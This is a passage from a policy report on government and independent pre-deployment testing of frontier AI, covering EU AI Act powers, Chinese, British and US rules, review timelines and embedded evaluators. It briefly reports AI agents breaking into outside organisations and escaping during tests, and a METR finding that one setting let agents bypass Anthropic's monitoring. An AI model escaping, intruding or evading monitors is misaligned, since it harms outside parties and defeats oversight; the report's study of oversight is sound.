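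Under one of the two exceptions Samwald and colleagues allow, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable tests, apart from negligible differences, and must have no other features that materially increase the risk. This could exempt many small updates, but not a model with a large jump in capability.

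The other exception is for a developer that has searched early but found no qualified evaluators. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. If the developer waited for the call to close and then gave the chosen evaluators another 20 business days, the process would take eight weeks. It can avoid most of this delay by finding evaluators before the model is ready. If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty from the missing tests.

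The Code is more specific about access than the published British and American agreements. Under the Code, evaluators should, where appropriate, get access to the model's internal calculations, its step-by-step reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

These outsiders do not have to work for a government. The AI Office is developing a way to score their qualifications and their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A strict standard would make their findings more credible, but it could also leave so few qualified teams that developers would wait longer for an evaluator, even if the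 tests took no longer.

The Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a workshop on the subject for January 2027. Open questions include whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and how long a developer could delay publication of the findings. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could start testing a new model sooner, but they might find it harder to stay independent.

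Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone is not enough, because developers still make important judgements themselves, including when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would show what a developer decided without requiring a particular decision. For time limits, this could mean disclosing whether a team stopped because its results had settled or because the launch date had arrived, which might differ between two companies that each allowed 20 business days.

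### The Commission's own power to test

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also have the AI Office, or independent experts, evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from member states.

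Under the law, the Office "may" conduct evaluations, so it does not have to test every frontier model. Developers do not have to wait while it decides whether to test theirs, but one that receives a formal request for access must comply or risk a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. AISI has to negotiate for such access.

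Each request must set a deadline for the developer to provide access, but that deadline does not limit how long the Commission can test. The rules on access set no standard length for an evaluation comparable to the Code's 20 business days.

If the Commission later plans to fine a developer, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, to protect the company's right to a defence. This period comes after the findings, so a dispute could take much longer than the test that led to it.

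Under the same regulation, the Commission's strongest power over a launch is to order interim measures in urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It could not use this power simply to get more time to test a model, but it might be able to if a developer refused a valid request for access to a dangerous model.

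It is less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to models still in development, and no public decision has settled the question. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape in this way. A developer might use a similar argument to refuse the AI Office access to an unreleased model. However, the Act requires developers to give notice as soon as they know a model will qualify, and the Code requires risk assessment during development. The power to keep a model off the market would also be of little use if officials could act only after its launch.

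### The first uses of the EU powers

The AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information rather than testing their models. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in such dealings and 29 August was a Saturday.

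One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. By 9 November, about 11 weeks after the first date, officials were still analysing the replies on safety, according to ECO. The previous Friday, they had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

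Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible, but by her account the Commission was still collecting information. Press descriptions of an EU "investigation" into the two companies therefore go further than what she said.

The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments are ready, the AI Office may have to rely on outside experts or test models on the developers' systems. The July 2026 incidents are a good reason not to rush this work.

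Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, has already tested American models, but only after their release. It got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after its release to selected partners. Clubic gives five months because it counts from an Anthropic announcement in April.

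Both figures measure the wait before ENISA could start, not how long it had access. They are also weak evidence of how quickly the EU can use its legal powers, because the evidence fits a negotiated arrangement better than a legal order. In June, before the powers took effect, Anthropic agreed in principle to provide Mythos 5, and it handed the model over in September. Clubic presents the access as an early use of the AI Act, but the Commission did not say whether political pressure had produced the agreement.

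### China's assessment of public AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This includes most general chatbots. The measures do not apply to companies that use a model only internally.

In practice, a company tests its own service and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Local and national officials then review the documents and test the model with their own questions. This process is much closer to a government test before launch than anything in the EU rules.

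A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the tests are meant to address, including content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse.

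A model could pass these tests and still be able to carry out a dangerous cyberattack. The pass mark also reflects a different purpose from AISI's testing. An error rate of up to 10% may be tolerable for unsuitable answers, but AISI treats even one universal jailbreak as a serious finding.

The formal deadlines cover only part of the process. Under separate rules on algorithms, a company must file within 10 working days of starting its service, and the regulator has 30 working days to register a complete filing. The 2023 measures set no time limit for the security assessment. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed the assessment the first time, without a clear explanation, and passed on its second attempt after a process lasting months. This is only one company's experience, but it shows that the whole review can take longer than the 30 working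 days, or six weeks, allowed for registration.

### The British debate on a testing law

British law does not require developers to submit models for testing, but ministers have not ruled out such a requirement. On 8 July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also defended the voluntary system, noting that AISI already had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

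That defence became weaker in September, when AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch. But a British law making testing a condition of sale in Britain might not have helped, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Such a law would have more effect on models that developers want to sell to British customers, because developers who refused AISI access would lose those sales.

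eWeek points out that a law would also have to define what AISI tests. A model on its own can do much less than the same model with internet access, passwords and permission to run software. If the law covered only the model, evaluators could miss dangers that appear when a company turns it into an agent. If it covered every new combination of tools, developers might need a test for each product update.

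The government has not published a time limit for such tests. A fixed limit would protect developers from a slow evaluator, but the period should start only when AISI has working access to the model. Otherwise a developer could use up part of it by supplying a model with technical faults.

### US bills and state laws

No federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, and creating such a duty would probably require Congress to act.

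The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without complying with the programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but this deadline would not limit how long it could test a model.

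A regulator that could block models, as the three later bills would allow the Commerce Department to do, would need a time limit for each review and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If the developer could go ahead after a missed deadline, the maximum delay would be predictable, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through. If the developer had to keep waiting, a staff shortage could stop releases altogether.

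Congress has also considered a more modest bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written CAISI into law. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. The bill would have kept testing voluntary, but a legal basis of this kind would make it harder for a president to move or close the centre.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require the government to test the model. Large developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

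New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Neither state requires a government test or approval before release.

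## Do agreements make reviews shorter or longer?

An evaluation agreement probably shortens the preparation for each test, but it can also commit a developer to a review that would not otherwise have happened. How long evaluators had access is unknown for almost every tested model, so outsiders can't compare a developer's reviews before and after it signed an agreement. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from a few recorded reviews and other industries.

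### Shorter than what?

Without an agreement, a developer might release its models with no government review, negotiate access again for every model, or face a legally required review. The table shows the likely effect of an agreement compared with each alternative.

| Alternative | Negotiation time | Access window | Added delay | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government review | Longer | Longer | The same or longer | No report to compare |
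| Fresh talks for each model | Longer at first, shorter in total after enough models | Either | The same or shorter | Shorter if the agreement settles publication |
| Compulsory review | Longer | Either | Usually shorter, because the developer need not wait | Either |

A longer access window can give more thorough results without delaying the launch if it overlaps with the developer's own tests.

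An agreement could save time compared with no review if evaluators find a fault that would otherwise force the developer to withdraw the model after launch. But reviewed models can still be withdrawn. The US government tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch, then forced the model off the market three days after it launched.

A compulsory review would remove most of the bargaining over access, but it could also delay a release. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Few models would likely meet that threshold. But officials would need strong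 evidence before blocking one, and gathering it could take longer than preparing the informal findings they give developers now.

### How an agreement can save time

Agreements most obviously save time on legal work, because two sides that have already settled confidentiality terms don't need to draft them again for each model. Charnock and colleagues argue in their January 2026 paper on access levels that common standards would reduce the time companies and evaluators spend negotiating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends contract templates for the same reason. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures the saving.

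A developer can also reuse the accounts, secure computers and staff contacts that it set up for an earlier review. After the Hugging Face break-in, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They spent six, because they had to go back to clarify questions and fix limitations in drafts of their report. A team that already knew the company's data might have needed fewer visits, although this was an incident investigation, not a pre-deployment evaluation.

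Early notice lets evaluators prepare tests before a model arrives, but an agreement doesn't guarantee them much time with the model. According to the January paper, AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By then Anthropic had agreements with the British and US governments. The evaluations may have been short because the preparations worked well or because Anthropic was in a hurry. Either way, the agreements did not give AISI the weeks that its 2024 plan set aside for a worrying model.

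Running government tests alongside the developer's own work probably saves the most time, because it can remove the added delay. OpenAI's work with AISI from May to August 2025 is the best evidence that this is practical, though it covered the safeguards of two products. Evaluators could start even earlier. *Embedded Assessments* cites Apollo Research's view that evaluators can test checkpoints during training, through the same kind of connection that customers use, without delaying the release.

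### How an agreement can add time

The whole evaluation is an added step for a developer that would otherwise have released its model without review. The staggered launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that government involvement can postpone a public release, although OpenAI's own plans may explain some of the 13-day gap.

A maximum review time can also become the usual one. Once the US order allowed 30 days, a developer that planned for all 30 had little reason to press for a faster review, and officials had little reason to finish in ten days. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

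Renegotiating an agreement repeats some of the original legal work. There is no sign that testing stopped while CAISI revised its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But even an agreement with no end date may not last, because a new administration or a change in the law could require further revisions.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that security conditions, such as vetting evaluators and escorting them through a developer's offices, can slow a review. Requests for access beyond the original terms can also delay it. But an agreement may not be the cause of this delay, since a careful developer would want similar protection without one. Hurel and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which developers who fear leaks restrict access and leave evaluators without the information they need. An agreement that settles the security rules early could make a developer more willing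 to open its systems.

Limits on staff access, such as those reported for the US framework, could matter more because they may stop the developer's engineers from testing the model during the review. The published accounts don't show whether this has delayed a model.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose that an agreement takes 120 days to negotiate and then saves 15 days of setup for each model. These numbers are invented, but they show how the balance works:

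models needed to break even = negotiation days ÷ setup days saved per model = 120 ÷ 15 = 8

At four models a year, the agreement repays its negotiation time after two years. The result changes quickly with the saving:

| Setup days saved per model | Models needed | Time at four models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 6 years |
| 10 | 12 | 3 years |
| 15 | 8 | 2 years |
| 30 | 4 | 1 year |

If new security checks took up five of the 15 days saved on each model, the saving would fall to ten days and the agreement would have to cover 12 models to make up for the time spent negotiating it. A developer releasing four models a year would reach that number as a 36-month agreement, such as Google DeepMind's with Britain, ran out. Even if the saving stayed at 15 days, a 60-day renegotiation would raise the number of models needed from eight to 12, because the two sides would have spent 180 days in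 talks.

This calculation gives a day of negotiation the same weight as a day of setup, but a day of negotiation usually delays releases less. Lawyers can negotiate while engineers train the next model, and under a voluntary system the developer can release its current models in the meantime. All 120 days can therefore pass without delaying any release. Negotiation causes a delay only if the developer holds back a finished model until it has signed, perhaps because officials have asked it to.

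The 15 days of setup may not delay the release by 15 days either. Suppose a developer needs 30 days for its own tests, the government needs 20, and both can start on the same day. If the government first spends 15 days on setup, it finishes on day 35 and the release is five days late. An agreement that removes the setup lets the government finish on day 20, which is 15 days sooner, but brings the release forward by only five days. If the government needed only ten days for its tests, the release would be on time with or without the agreement.

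### What drug review suggests

Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which commits to goals for how quickly it will review their applications. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA now aims to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. Both periods start after a 60-day initial check, so a standard review takes about a year from submission.

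After the law passed, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The deadlines were not the only cause, because the fees had also paid for more reviewers. For AI, this suggests that a time limit works best when evaluators also get the money to meet it. The US order set a 30-day limit but relied on existing budgets.

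The fees are large by the standards of AI testing. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year, and three fees of that size would exceed CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

Deadlines may also affect the quality of decisions. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, and suggested that reviewers had hurried. The FDA disputed their data, so the finding is not settled.

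The comparison has limits. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States without approval, so a deadline protects it from waiting indefinitely. An AI developer doesn't need that protection because it can release a model whenever it likes. FDA reviewers mostly assess trial results that the company has spent years collecting, but AI evaluators run many of the tests themselves. Unlike a drug's active ingredient, a model may also change from week to week during the review. AISI and CAISI are more independent than private evaluators partly because developers don't pay them, so industry fees would reduce that independence.

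### Embedded evaluators

The EU AI Office is also considering embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks, months or indefinitely. They have access similar to an employee's, so they can question staff, read internal documents and examine a model during training.

The idea of AI companies hosting a team of evaluators became prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that its members would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains models. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no specific promise.

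METR had already run a trial in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems, which suggests a short test from outside would probably have missed it.

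Since the September pledges, the two companies have made different arrangements. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and may need Anthropic's approval to publish.

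OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not given them the employee-level access Altman promised.

Embedding evaluators could save time in the same ways as an agreement, and could save more of it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues favour a continuous presence because it avoids repeated setup and lets evaluators investigate a change or an incident without arranging a new visit. Government staff already do this in other industries. At least two federal inspectors are based at every US nuclear power plant, and bank regulators keep a permanent team at the largest banks. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, by contrast, come from private organisations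 that the company chose.

### The White House accord's outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September adds another outside check. Its six signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

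Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government reviews in the June executive order. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to meet the accord, so one outside team may serve as both embedded evaluator and auditor.

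### Can outsiders replace government tests?

Auditors and embedded evaluators can't fully replace government testing because they mostly do different work. An auditor may find that a company's monitoring works well without measuring whether the model could break into a hospital's network. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. Private teams also can't run the NSA's classified benchmark unless the government gives them access.

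An embedded team could still shorten government tests if its contract allowed it to tell officials which checkpoint changed, which safeguards were unfinished and which results looked doubtful. Government staff could then spend more of the access window on weapons knowledge and other classified subjects. No public example of this exists yet.

In the short term, embedding could have the opposite effect. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect that some may have to move staff off pre-deployment evaluations. Governments recruit from the same small group of specialists.

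Amodei (2026), the main advocate of embedding evaluators, proposes it in addition to testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, lists the two as separate parts of a future law. State agencies or licensed private organisations would run the compulsory tests, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek trade outlet InfoCom. Licensed testers could therefore take over some government work even if embedded evaluators did not.

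Companies have proposed this kind of substitution before. In early 2025, Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISI under which developers could test a model once and share the results with several national institutes. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale argued that governments would find their own testing systems expensive and slow to build, though it had a commercial interest in that argument because it sells AI testing.

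### Speed against depth

Reuters reported that AI companies were promoting external evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, argued that companies worried about delay forget that a model going rogue is itself a business risk.

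Evaluators mostly ask for more time. The January paper on access says they often get days rather than weeks, and that longer windows let them design tests for a particular model and repeat those that went wrong. It also says that longer windows take up developers' staff time and can interfere with release schedules. A fixed period lets developers plan for this, but according to *Embedded Assessments*, a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. The paper describes an alternative in which testing continues until evaluators have met agreed criteria, up to a maximum length. An agreement could set the criteria and the maximum length in advance.

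Critics doubt that voluntary arrangements will produce thorough enough reviews, however long they take. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders see. Anthropic is paying Accenture, an existing business partner, for embedded evaluation, although a group of evaluators has argued that embedded teams should have no other significant business with the developer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

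Amodei now argues that development should be slower. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first. Evaluators could use either period for testing, and a 30-day government review would fit within the longer one. But the wait would apply to the model's use in research, so evaluators would get more time before a public release only if the developer delayed that too. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and such a model would be banned however long its review took.
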